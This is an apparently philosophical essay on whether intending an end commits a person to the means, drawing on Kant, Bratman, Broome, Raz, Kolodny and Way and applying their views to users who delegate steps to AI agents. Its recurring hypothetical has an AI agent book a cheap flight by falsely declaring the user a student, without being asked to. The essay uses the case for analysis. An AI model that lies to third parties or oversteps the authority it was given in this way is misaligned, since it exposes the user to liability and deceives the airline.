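# Does intending an end make an AI agent's chosen means your own?

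## Ends, means and a user who leaves the means to an AI agent

Instrumental rationality is the capacity to take suitable means to one's ends. A woman exercises it when she decides to attend a meeting abroad, sees that she will have to fly, and decides to fly. She fails to exercise it if she still intends to attend and believes she will get there only if she decides to fly, but does not decide to fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports considerable agreement that anyone who combines such attitudes violates some requirement, but much less agreement about what the requirement is or whether people have reason to obey it.

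Philosophers have mostly studied the requirement in a single person, who sets the end, works out the means and carries them out. With an AI agent, the user states a goal and the software chooses the steps, which may include one that she would never have chosen or one that wrongs somebody else. Such a step can seem to be hers because it served a goal she intended. Whether it is hers depends on what intending an end commits a person to, and on what "hers" means.

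### From an instruction to a booked flight

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that receives a goal and chooses and carries out steps toward it with software tools. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's programming agent Codex, describes the core of all such agents as a loop. The program around the model passes it the user's input, and the model generates either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to other software to do something such as run a search or fill in a form. The result is added to the text the model works from, and the model generates the next call. According to OpenAI's own account of Codex, a single request can set off many of these rounds before a closing message returns control to the user. In an example from Anthropic, the company that makes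 the Claude models, a user tells an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim in her company's system. Conventional software needed an instruction for every intermediate action. Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that with an agent, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means". The human can also specify limits. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a person who supplies an end goal and constraints and leaves the rest to the system because she might find it impossible to spell out every step in advance.

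In a hypothetical case, a user in Berlin tells an agent on Wednesday morning to get her to a meeting in Lisbon by noon on Thursday for under 400 euros. Only flying is fast enough. The agent finds three flights that meet both conditions. Flight A costs 180 euros. Flight B costs 150 euros and has one stop. Flight C costs 120 euros, but this is a student fare, which the user can get only by falsely declaring that she is a student. The agent enters the false declaration and books Flight C.

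Her instruction did not require the agent to choose flight C. Any of the three flights would have brought her to Lisbon in time and left more than half of her budget unspent, and she had not asked for the lowest price. Still, C gets her to the meeting, and the agent booked it to achieve the goal she had set.

### Intention, desire and prediction

To intend something is to be settled on doing it or bringing it about. A person can intend to do something later, do one thing with the intention of achieving another, or do something intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main problem in the philosophy of intention is how these three are related. Intention for the future matters most in the Lisbon case, because the user forms hers on Wednesday and many steps must happen before Thursday noon.

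Desires are subject to fewer rational constraints than intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, imagines wanting both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. He can rationally have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman's explanation is that intentions help people coordinate what they do over time and with one another, and for that purpose it should be possible to carry out all of a person's intentions together, given what the person believes. Even a person's strongest desire is not necessarily an intention. The user might want a week by the sea more than anything else without having committed herself to going.

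Predicting an outcome is also different from intending it. She may be certain that she will land in Lisbon tired without intending to be tired. Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Many think it does, and can cite Paul Grice's observation that "I intend to go, but I might not go" sounds odd. Bratman thinks a video-game player can consistently intend to hit a difficult target while doubting that he will. The disagreement matters for instrumental rationality because, if intending involves believing, someone who intends an end but not a means she thinks she must intend to achieve it may have made a mistake in her beliefs. Some philosophers explain the whole requirement to intend necessary means this way.

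### Ends, means and plans with gaps

An end is what a person intends to achieve through further steps. The same goal can be an end relative to those steps and a means to something else. The user needs a flight to reach the meeting, so reaching it is the end the flight serves, but it may also be a step toward a contract.

A means is a step that helps to bring the end about, and causing the end is only one way of helping. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, but playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition of attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all of these as means, along with steps that have only some chance of helping. Buying a plane ticket is like registering for the conference, because it doesn't itself move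 her any closer to Lisbon but she can't board without it.

A necessary means is one without which the end will not come about. A sufficient means would achieve the end, though others might achieve it too. The difference affects which means a person can coherently leave out. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller intends to go to Alaska and believes he could get there by air or by sea. He is not obviously incoherent if he has no intention to fly, since he may think the ship cheaper and intend to sail. In the Lisbon case, the deadline makes flying necessary. Flights A, B and C are each sufficient, cancellations aside, but none of them is necessary. The false declaration is necessary for booking C at 120 euros, as the agent did, but not for reaching Lisbon, which is the end the user set.

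People seldom settle an end and all the means to it at once. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on this fact, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. A partial plan fixes an end and leaves steps open, and a subplan fills in some of those steps. Bratman summarizes the theory in *Moore on Intention and Volition* with an example in which his plans narrow his options before he chooses among them according to his desires. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he must work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost to choose between them.

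As a person fills in her plans, she should keep them consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and her subplans should always be at least as extensive as she believes success requires at that time. If they fall short, her plans suffer from what Bratman calls means-end incoherence. She can therefore leave some decisions for later. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. She may reason about these at any time, but must do so once her plan is in danger of becoming incoherent. Leaving gaps also makes sense for creatures with limited time and knowledge, because the world may change before a detailed plan for the far future is of any use.

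On Wednesday morning the user's plan has a gap of this sort. She has decided to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday but has not chosen a flight, and she has done nothing wrong so far. Without an agent, she would have to fill the gap herself before the seats sold out, but here she stops at the partial plan while the software works out a sequence of searching, comparing, declaring and paying. Bratman's own plan also relies on another person, since it has to fit with his spouse's plans for meeting him when he arrives, but his spouse does not choose his steps for him. The 1988 paper is a design for artificial reasoners as well as an account of human ones, and in both cases a single reasoner adopts the end, finds the means and forms the further intention. When the person has the end and the software finds the means, it is an open question whether she acquires any new intention when the agent fills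 the gap.

### What coheres and what there is reason to do

Suppose the user did intend C to be booked. We can ask whether that intention fits with her other attitudes. We can also ask whether she had any reason to form it, or ought to have formed it, which is what a friend advising her would want to know. ("Ought" is stronger, since she could have a real reason to form the intention but better reasons not to.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy organizes the subject around this contrast between rational coherence and reasons, and its examples show how far the two can diverge.

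The starkest example concerns a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He intends to do so, and he knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent, but whether he ought to intend it depends on the theory of reasons. He ought to on theories that derive reasons from what a person most desires. On theories that derive them from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, he presumably ought not to, even though his attitudes would then be incoherent.

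A person who isn't wicked can still, through ignorance, have a coherent intention that she has no reason to carry out. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic coheres with everything she wants and believes. But if her reasons depend on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to drink the mixture. Coherence can also be narrower or wider. Suppose a man who cares most about his health intends, out of habit, to smoke, and so intends to light up. His two intentions fit each other, but both conflict with what he wants on the whole.

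The user's position can be read in the same two ways. An intention to book C might fit her intention to reach Lisbon, but whether she has reason to book it is a separate question. C costs her 60 euros less than A and 30 less than B, which is perhaps some reason to book it, but it involves lying to an airline, which is a reason not to. The fit between her intentions does not determine which reason is stronger. Many philosophers hold that reasons for an end are also reasons for the means to it, but they disagree about which means this applies to and how strong the resulting reasons are.

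### Four ways for a step to be the user's own

Someone who calls the booking of C "the user's own" may therefore be making any of four claims, each of which depends on different facts: that she intends it, that she is rationally required to intend it, that her reasons support it, or that she has authorized it.

Whether she intends it depends on her state of mind, specifically on whether she is settled on having that booking made. One sign is what she would tend to do if it failed. Bratman observes that someone who has planned to take a cab at six will normally try for another if he misses the first. A user who intended the booking of C would likewise tend to look for another way of getting it if the airline's website rejected the declaration. If she would readily fly with A instead, that is evidence that she didn't intend the booking of C, but not proof, since people also give up things they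 did intend.

A rational requirement depends on how the end a user intends combines with her beliefs about what she must intend to reach it. The requirement's exact wording is disputed, but on any wording a person can be subject to it and violate it, which is why philosophers speak of incoherence. The user can also intend a means that no requirement picks out. If she looked at the three fares and chose A for its direct route, she would intend to take A, even though B would also have got her to the meeting.

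Reasons may support taking a flight that she has never heard of. On Wednesday morning, before any search, A might already be the flight she has most reason to take, because it is honest, direct and well within her budget, even though she has no intention about A at that point. The madman's case is the opposite, at least for those who think that reasons come from value, because his intention to press the button coheres with his end but no good reason supports it.

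Authorization, finally, depends on what she has permitted another to do on her behalf. If she tells the agent to pay for A or B, whichever still has seats, she has authorized it to book B without being settled on B. If she has decided to book A herself and told the agent to buy nothing, she intends to book A, but the agent has no authority to book it. People also authorize things they have good reason to forbid, for example by signing a bad contract without reading it. The law has its own tests for how far authority over a goal extends to the steps toward it, and the results may not match what she had in mind.

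An answer on one of these points therefore does not settle the others. Proof that the user had authorized the agent to book any flight under 400 euros would not show whether she intended a false declaration. Even if she did not intend one, she could still have authorized it.

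## What the requirement to intend necessary means says

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant claimed that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are within his power, so far as reason governs what he does. The last clause allows for people who set themselves an end and then shrink from what it requires. The word "indispensable" excludes cases like that of the traveller to Alaska, who can either fly or sail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kant with inspiring the modern focus on intentions and on beliefs about necessary means. But his sentence doesn't settle whether the means must really be indispensable or the person need only believe they are. Nor does it settle whether someone who wills the end but not the means must give up the end or will the means.

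### Two exact versions

The philosopher John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, puts his best attempt at a precise statement in a footnote. With its clauses rearranged, it comes to this. Rationality requires of N that, if at time t

- N intends that e,
- N believes that e will be so only if m is so, and
- N believes that m will be so only if she herself intends at t that m,

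then N intends at t that m.

N is a person, t is a time, and e and m stand for propositions, so the end and the means can be states of affairs as well as actions. In Broome's example, N is the Queen and t is ten o'clock on the evening of 2 March 2006. The end, e, is that she catches a plane at ten the next morning, and the means, m, is that she is awake at six. Suppose that on that evening she intends to catch the plane, believes she will catch it only if she is awake at six, and believes she will be awake then only if she now intends to be. Then she is irrational if she does not intend to be awake at six. The third clause is the dependence condition, which excuses her from intending to be awake if she expects to be up anyway to feed the corgis. The word "herself" means that the belief must be one the Queen has about herself as herself. If she saw a sleepy woman in a mirror and thought "that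 woman will wake only if she intends to", without realizing she was looking at herself, that belief would not count.

Niko Kolodny's 2008 version of the principle, which he labels ME, includes one belief where Broome's includes two. It rules out intending an end and believing that the end will come about only if one intends a certain means, while not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Kolodny and John Brunero adds the condition that all of this holds at the same time, which Broome's t also ensures.

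In ordinary cases the two versions agree, because Broome's two beliefs together imply Kolodny's one. If the Queen will catch the plane only if she is awake, and will be awake only if she intends to be, then she will catch it only if she intends to be awake. The versions can differ when the end requires the intention but not the action. Jonathan Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends to drink an unpleasant toxin. Someone who intends to win the money believes she will win only if she intends to drink, so Kolodny's version applies to her. But she knows she can win without drinking, so Broome's version requires nothing of her.

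Neither version depends on whether the end is worth pursuing. Way explains why with the example of a visitor to a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes he must stand in line for it, but does not intend to stand in line. Even if he should not be at the fair at all, something has gone wrong in his thinking, and we can see that without knowing what reasons he has to ride.

### Belief, doubt and delay

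Both versions apply according to what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. Broome makes this point against a looser wording, on which rationality requires people to take whatever is in fact the means to their ends. He replies that a person could fail to do that and be entirely rational, because she might have no idea that this was the means and no evidence of it. If the user in Berlin wrongly believed that a night train would get her to Lisbon by noon, she could intend to be there without intending to fly and still meet the requirement, though she would be mistaken about timetables. If she wrongly believed that flights A and B had sold out, the requirement would apply to her as if they had.

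Both versions also have trouble because belief falls short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do. He also thinks there is a very small chance that he could make it by bicycle. He can consistently think both, just as someone can believe she locked the door while admitting a slight chance that she didn't. If he intends to arrive on time, he is incoherent on either version, yet it seems reasonable for him to get on the bicycle and pedal hard.

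One response, which the encyclopedia associates with Nuñez (2020), is that the cyclist may rationally intend to arrive on time after all. In that case the requirement as stated is too strict, and the belief it mentions would have to be closer to certainty. The encyclopedia's alternative is that arriving on time may be his goal or aim without being something he intends. This fits the idea that to intend something is to be settled on it, since the cyclist seems settled on trying rather than on arriving. It fits less well with Bratman's video-game player, who intends to hit a target while doubting that he will.

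The requirement also depends on when the person must form the intention. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Joseph Raz (2005) argues that a person can lack an intention to take a means she thinks necessary without being irrational. Suppose a man's goal is to give up smoking. His gradual schemes have failed, and he now believes that only stopping altogether will work. He is still smoking while he works up the resolve to adopt that plan. Raz thinks he is not yet irrational, because building up resolve first can be useful or even essential.

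This is a good objection to Broome's rough statement that we must intend whatever we believe is necessary to our ends, but it does not seem to apply to Broome's exact formula. If the smoker thinks he can still form the intention next week, he does not believe that he will stop only if he intends to stop now, so the formula's third clause is not true of him. Nor is it true of the user who has not yet chosen a flight on Wednesday morning, provided she believes that she could decide later and still get a seat.

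### The ruler and his rival

The encyclopedia's example of a dangerous end is a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose that he doesn't intend to kill him. His attitudes are incoherent, but what does rationality require him to do about it? The answer depends on where the words "rationality requires" go:

- Narrow scope: if you intend the end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
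- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend the end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend the means, you intend the means.

On the narrow reading, if a person intends the end and has the belief, rationality requires them to intend the means. On the wide reading, which Broome's formula follows, rationality requires only that the whole conditional "if they intend the end and have the belief, they intend the means" be true of the person.

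The narrow reading leads to a grim conclusion if we also assume that people ought to do whatever rationality requires:

1. The ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival.
2. Rationality requires anyone with that intention and that belief to intend to kill the rival.
3. So rationality requires the ruler to intend to kill his rival.
4. People ought to do whatever rationality requires of them.
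5. So the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

By deciding to seek power, the ruler would make it true that he ought to intend a murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping because he would be creating a justification from his own attitudes alone, like someone lifting himself by his bootstraps. Broome says he learned from Bratman's 1987 book that this cannot be done, because an end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it does not give anyone a reason to pursue it.

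Way argues against softening the conclusion to say only that the ruler has some reason to intend the killing, which better reasons outweigh. This weaker claim would no longer explain what is wrong with incoherence, because people constantly fail to do things they have some reason to do, and are often right not to do them. The visitor who intends to ride the rollercoaster but not to stand in line for it has definitely gone wrong, so a weak reason to stand in line cannot be the whole explanation.

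A defender of the narrow reading could instead reject the assumption that people ought to do what rationality requires. Nothing about what the ruler ought to do would then follow from his incoherence. But Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, argues that the narrow reading is implausible even as a claim about rationality alone. Suppose a man intends to do something obviously crazy and believes that some equally crazy step is necessary for it. It is hard to accept that rationality requires him to intend that step. If he comes to his senses and drops the project, he does not seem to have failed to do anything rationality required.

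The wide reading avoids these results because it forbids only one combination of attitudes, which is intending an end and believing that one must intend the means to achieve it, while not intending the means. The ruler can therefore become coherent in three ways. He can intend to kill his rival, give up his intention to stay in power, or stop believing that he must intend the killing to stay there. Even if he ought to do one of these things, it does not follow that he ought to intend the killing.

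The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers a ruler who is psychologically unable to give up either the end or the belief. He can then be coherent only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take whatever means are necessary to do what they ought, then he ought to intend the killing after all.

Way's survey *The Normativity of Rationality* reports several replies. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that an intention must be something the person is able to change. Bratman would restrict the requirement of coherence, and Way would restrict the principle that someone who ought to achieve an end ought to take the necessary means to it. The problem does not arise for a ruler who could abdicate if he chose to. But it shows that the wide reading, combined with the claim that people ought to be coherent, prevents bootstrapping only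 if a person can actually become coherent without intending the means.

### Raz and Broome on detaching a reason

Raz agrees with Broome that adopting an end does not give anyone a reason to pursue it. But in an earlier paper, *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he argues that the wide reading does not rule out such reasons. He is criticizing the view that people have a reason to take the means if they intend the end. To keep the argument simple, he assumes that the supposed means really is the means to the end, and writes about taking it rather than intending it.

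He argues that a person goes against this reason only if she intends the end and fails to take the means. She can avoid that by giving up the end or by taking the means. Either would comply with her reason, so she has a reason to do each. She has no reason to do both, since doing one leaves nothing for the other to achieve. The argument implies that if the ruler has a reason to be coherent, he has a reason to kill his rival.

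Raz accepts that this reason might be outweighed, so he does not conclude that anyone in this position ought to take the means. But this does little to help Broome or R. Jay Wallace, another defender of the wide reading, because they wanted to explain why failing to take the means is irrational without allowing that intending an end gives any reason to take them.

Raz's step seems harmless in everyday cases. Mark Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, illustrates it with someone who has a reason to buy a gallon of milk in a shop that stocks two brands. She plausibly has a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, but no further reason to buy both. But if she ought to buy a gallon of milk, it does not follow that she ought to buy brand A.

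Broome rejects the step, whose general form he calls factual detachment of a reason. It goes from "you have a reason (to do Y if X)" and "X" to "you have a reason to do Y". The same pattern is a known fallacy when "necessarily" replaces "you have a reason". Necessarily, if Ann is a widow, she has been married. Ann is a widow, but it does not follow that she has necessarily been married, because she could have stayed single all her life. So the inference about reasons needs its own argument.

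Broome looks for one in what Raz calls the facilitative principle. According to this principle, when nothing defeats a person's reason to do something, she has a reason to follow any one, but only one, of the possible plans that would help her do it. To support Raz's conclusion, "any one" would have to mean "each one", and Broome thinks the principle is then false. Suppose you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could eat the lunch in front of you, or you could kill yourself. Broome says that you have a reason to eat the lunch and no reason at all to kill yourself. The fact that death would prevent hunger would not count at all against even a very slight reason to go on living. In the same way, the ruler might have a reason to give up power and none to kill his rival, although doing either would make him coherent.

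In reply, Raz accepts the reading that Broome considers false. He points out that having strong reasons not to do something does not show that you have no reason to do it. He also suggests that Broome's example persuades us partly because of how we talk about reasons. Here he draws on Schroeder, who observes that when someone tells us there is a reason to do something, we assume the reason is weighty enough to be worth mentioning. Schroeder's example is that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds false, and only a little less absurd when he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. But it becomes easier to accept once he explains that he thinks this reason is about as poor as reasons can get. Raz therefore asks us to imagine someone whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening, when the flower will die within a couple of days anyway.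 He asks whether it is still obvious that avoiding hunger is no reason at all for this person to die.

This defence weakens Raz's own objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defender of the wide reading can reply that the ruler may also have a tiny reason to intend to kill his rival, which sounds absurd to mention only because the reasons against are overwhelming. Raz can still say that Broome and Wallace are not entitled to this reply, since they deny that ends provide reasons.

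But the principle he needs has strange results even without the wide reading. The survey *The Normativity of Rationality* notes that if you have a reason to take each way of doing what you ought to do, then whenever you ought not to do something, you have a reason to do anything that would prevent it, however terrible or crazy. If you ought not to attend a party, for instance, you would have a reason to break your own legs. So the principle is a more likely source of the trouble than the wide reading.

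### Broome's change of mind

Raz's argument begins by supposing that people have a reason to be coherent. Broome used to write as if they did. Around the time of *Normative requirements* (Broome 1999), he presented requirements of coherence as a central part of what is normative, and he later acknowledged that he had often used "ought" to express them. By 2005 he thought this had been careless, and he considered it an open question whether people necessarily have a reason to do what rationality requires.

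Broome explains the question by comparing rationality with other sources of requirements. Convention requires you to offer your right hand when you mean to shake hands, and offering your left is incorrect by that standard. Whether you have any reason to follow the convention is a further question, and we can ask the same about the requirements of law, grammar and prudence. Broome calls a source of requirements normative if, necessarily, you have a reason to do whatever it requires. In a companion paper, *Does rationality give us reasons?* (2005), he argues that there are no grounds for saying that rationality is normative in this sense. The faculty of rationality may well be useful to have, but it does not follow that there is a reason to do each particular thing that rationality requires.

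Raz answers that rationality is not normative in this sense. Kolodny agrees, arguing in *Why be rational?* (2005) that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. Broome continues to insist that rationality and normativity are distinct subjects, and complains in *Rationality versus normativity* (2021) that philosophers often fail to respect the difference.

If people need not have a reason to be coherent, Raz's argument against the wide reading loses its premise. The fourth step in the argument about the ruler also lacks support, so even the narrow reading no longer implies that he ought to intend a murder. It may then seem unimportant which reading is right. According to Julian Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, Broome himself holds that whether a person is fully rational does not depend on the choice. The ruler's case shows why, since he violates the requirement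 on both readings as long as he has the end and the belief but not the intention to kill, and on neither if he changes any one of the three.

The readings still differ on what rationality requires of him while he keeps the end and the belief. On the narrow reading, it requires him to intend the killing, but on the wide reading it does not, or at least not because of this requirement. The difference matters to anyone who argues that a means is a person's own because rationality required her to intend it.

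### Whether the three ways out are equally good

The wide reading treats all three ways of becoming coherent alike, and critics have objected to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving up the belief about the means seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means. Giving up the end can also look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. *Asymmetry, Scope, and Rational Consistency* (Fink 2010) explores what would follow if a person could satisfy a conditional requirement only by doing what the second half of the conditional describes.

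The objection is easiest to see in a different kind of incoherence, believing that you ought to do something without intending to do it. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to visit her sick uncle but doesn't intend to. She could become coherent by deciding to visit him, which would be following her conscience. She could also notice that she isn't going to visit him and for that reason stop believing that she ought to, which would be rationalizing. Both would satisfy a wide requirement, and Schroeder concluded that the wide reading counts them as equally good. Something similar is true of means and ends. It is usually reasonable to decide to stand in line because you are going to ride the rollercoaster. It is usually irresolute to give up the ride because you are not going to stand in line, and it is plainly unreasonable to decide for that reason that the ride has no line.

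Way accepts that there is a difference in all these cases but denies that the wide reading has to explain it. Someone who satisfies the requirement has avoided one kind of irrationality but may still be irrational in other ways. For example, a person who believes something out of wishful thinking is not rational in believing it, even if it is a rational thing to believe. Way therefore adds what he calls basing principles, which concern the grounds on which people form, keep and drop their attitudes. The niece who rationalizes goes wrong because a prediction about what she will do is a bad ground for changing her mind about what she ought to do. This would be a mistake even if she had no duty to visit her uncle and her new belief was true.

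Schroeder had anticipated this kind of reply and thought it would bring back the narrow reading. If a further principle forbids the niece to give up her belief that she ought to visit her uncle, she can satisfy both principles only by intending the visit, so rationality seems to require that intention after all. Way answers that his principles forbid her only to give up the belief on bad grounds. She could still give it up on learning that her uncle is contagious. The wide requirement isn't redundant either, because someone can fail to intend what she believes she ought to do without basing any of her attitudes on bad grounds, and only the wide requirement, which demands coherence, explains what is wrong with her.

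Kolodny's version of the objection is about reasoning. He grants that people can become coherent without doing so rationally, since a bolt of lightning might jolt someone out of one of two contradictory beliefs. On his view, a wide requirement applies to two attitudes only if a person could reason her way out of the conflict in either direction. But reasoning has to start from an attitude, and the lack of an intention is not an attitude. So nobody can reason from not intending to visit her uncle to giving up the belief that she ought to, and Kolodny infers that the requirement is not wide.

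Way rejects the test because it is too demanding. The niece may know that she ought to visit her uncle, and she may have no rational way to stop believing it. Her attitudes still conflict, and the requirement still applies to her. This seems right, and it answers the charge that the wide reading makes rationalizing acceptable. But Way only sketches two possible accounts of good and bad grounds and doesn't choose between them, so much of what we want to say about becoming coherent depends on principles he hasn't worked out.

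### The last seat to Lisbon

Suppose the user in Berlin is booking for herself, without an agent. A and B have sold out. C still has a seat, but the airline will sell it only at the student fare, and she is not a student. She intends to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday. She believes that she will get there only if she declares that she is a student, and that she will do so only if she now intends to. She meets every condition in Broome's formula, where e is her arrival in Lisbon and m is the false declaration. If she keeps the intention and both beliefs but does not intend to make the declaration, she is incoherent.

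On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend the lie. If she also ought to do whatever rationality requires, then she ought to intend the lie only because she decided that morning to go to a meeting. On the wide reading, she can satisfy the requirement by intending the lie, giving up her goal of being in Lisbon by Thursday noon, or revising her beliefs about what it would take to get there.

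She needs evidence to revise those beliefs. She might telephone the airline and find that it will sell her the seat at the full fare, or discover another carrier with a flight that evening. If she persuades herself that something will turn up because she dislikes the thought of lying, her attitudes become coherent, but she has bad grounds for her new belief. She might instead think there is a very small chance of a cancellation on flight A and go to the airport with her bag packed, which would make her like the man with the bicycle. Perhaps she can still intend to reach Lisbon in time, or perhaps she can only have it as an aim.

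If she gives up the trip, it also matters why. She has a good reason if getting there would involve lying to the airline, but if she just can't be bothered to fill in the form, she may be irresolute, though her attitudes are just as coherent. Whether she should lie or give up the trip depends on her reasons, not on the requirement, and those reasons could favour the lie if she were flying to Lisbon to donate bone marrow to a dying patient. But her decision to be in Lisbon does not by itself commit her to the false declaration, because she may change her mind and stay in Berlin.

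## Means that will be taken whether or not the user intends them

When the user in Berlin was booking for herself and only flight C had a seat, the requirement applied to her partly because she believed that nobody would make the false declaration unless she intended to. If an agent does the booking, that belief may be false. She could then intend to be in Lisbon, know that she needs a seat, not intend to get one, and still be coherent. This follows from the third clause of Broome's formula, the dependence condition, which philosophers arrived at by thinking about alarm clocks and dentists.

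### The corgis, the donkey and the dentist

On the simplest version of the requirement, you must intend whatever you believe is necessary to an end you intend. A counterexample is the Queen, who believes she must be awake at six to catch her plane but will be up anyway to feed her corgis. As Broome describes the case, being awake at six is a side effect of something else she intends, so she is not irrational if she doesn't also intend it as a means to catching her plane.

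Broome gives a second example in his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, quoted in *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020). You intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and believe that you must wake at six, but your neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning and always wakes you. You don't need to intend to wake at six, because you believe it will happen anyway. The Queen will be awake because of another of her intentions, whereas the donkey would bray whatever you intended. Under the dependence condition, neither you nor the Queen needs to intend the means.

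Limiting the simple version to things people do would exclude waking up, which happens to a person, but Frances Kamm's dentist example shows that this limit is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who intends to remove your tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing you pain. Causing pain is something she does, but she need not intend it, because she believes that she will get the tooth out whether or not she intends to hurt you. She does need to intend to use her instruments, because the tooth won't come out otherwise. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, gives two similar examples about grading. If he intends to grade fairly and expects to hurt some students' feelings, he is not required to intend to hurt them. But if he thinks he will be fair only if he intends to hide the names on the papers, he is required to intend that.

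A defender of the simple version could reply that the pain accompanies the extraction but isn't a means to it. Broome, again following Kamm, gives another case that blocks this defence. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine, and believes that a large enough dose will also kill the patient. She also intends to admit a new patient. The hospital is full and she cannot move living patients out, so she believes that she can admit someone only by killing a patient who is already there. Here the death is a means to the end, because it frees a bed, and killing is something the doctor does. Even if her treatment is objectionable, she can consistently intend to admit the new patient without intending to kill anyone, since she believes that the morphine will kill the current patient anyway.

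Núñez knows of no one who denies that people in cases like these can be rational, and he has a good explanation of why they can. The doctor's belief connects her end with a death, but nothing she believes rules out admitting the new patient without *intending* a death, so her beliefs put no pressure on her to form that intention.

### "Implied by" and "up to"

Broome's 2013 version of the requirement states both connections explicitly. In the notation of his earlier formula, rationality requires of N that, if at time t

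- N intends that e,
- N believes that if m were not so, then because of that e would not be so, and
- N believes that if she did not herself intend m at t, then because of that m would not be so,

then N intends at t that m.

In Broome's terms, a means is "implied by" an end if the lack of that means would prevent the end, and it is "up to" a person if her not intending the means would prevent it. The requirement covers only means that she believes to be both. Waking at six is implied by your flying to Venice, but it isn't up to you, because the donkey will wake you then whether or not you intend it.

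Broome's 2005 formula has "only if" where the 2013 formula has "because", and the change is useful for discussing delegation. Suppose a woman is certain that she will have a seat and that she intends to have one. She might agree that she will have a seat only if she intends to, simply because she has ruled out having one without intending to. Under the 2013 wording, she has to answer a more definite question, which is whether she would still have a seat if she did not intend to.

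"Up to" also has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. We would normally say it is up to the Queen whether she is awake at six, since she could stay in bed and let a footman feed the dogs. In Broome's sense it is not up to her, because she will be awake without intending to be. Similarly, what an agent is doing may not be up to the user in this sense, even if the user can stop it at any moment.

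### Intentions that can wait

Raz's smoker could put off his intention because the dependence condition concerns only what a person must intend now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, which it credits to Kieran Setiya (2007). A student starting a doctorate intends to earn the degree and believes that, once her dissertation is finished, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She isn't clearly incoherent if she doesn't yet intend to submit it, since she may trust that she will form the intention when the time comes.

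*Why Cognitivism?*, a critique of the view that intending involves believing, reports that Setiya builds this point into his own version of the requirement. On his version, a person who intends an end must now intend a step if she believes she will not achieve the end unless her present intention leads her to take that step. The beginning student has no such belief about her paperwork. A student probably does have it if she must hand in the form by five o'clock today and knows she will forget unless she decides at once to do it.

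The traveller to Venice relies on a donkey, the student on her future self, and the Queen on an intention she already has for another purpose. None of them needs a present intention to take the means, because each expects the means to occur without one. The encyclopedia, following Raz, suggests that opportunities for instrumental incoherence may therefore be very rare. Most steps toward a distant end can wait, and some will happen anyway. If people can also hand many of the remaining steps to software, opportunities for incoherence should become rarer still.

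### Lisbon before and after the instruction

These philosophers were not writing about AI agents, and applying their condition to one goes beyond what they claim. But Broome's formula does not depend on whether a donkey, a person or a program makes the means occur.

Suppose again that flights A, B and C all have seats. It is eleven on Wednesday morning, and the user is about to enter a meeting that will last all afternoon. She expects the flights to be full by the time it ends. Let e be her being in Lisbon by noon on Thursday, and let m be her having a seat on a flight that arrives in time.

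Before she turns to the agent, she meets all of Broome's conditions:

1. She intends to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday.
2. She believes that if she had no seat, then for that reason she would not be there.
3. She believes that if she did not now intend to have a seat, she would go into her meeting without doing anything about one, and so would not get one.

If she keeps the end and both beliefs, she is incoherent unless she intends to have a seat. She has no time to compare fares, so she also believes she will get a seat only if she instructs the agent now and gives it access to her card. These steps are implied by her end and are up to her, so the requirement applies to them too. She takes both steps, and the agent begins to search.

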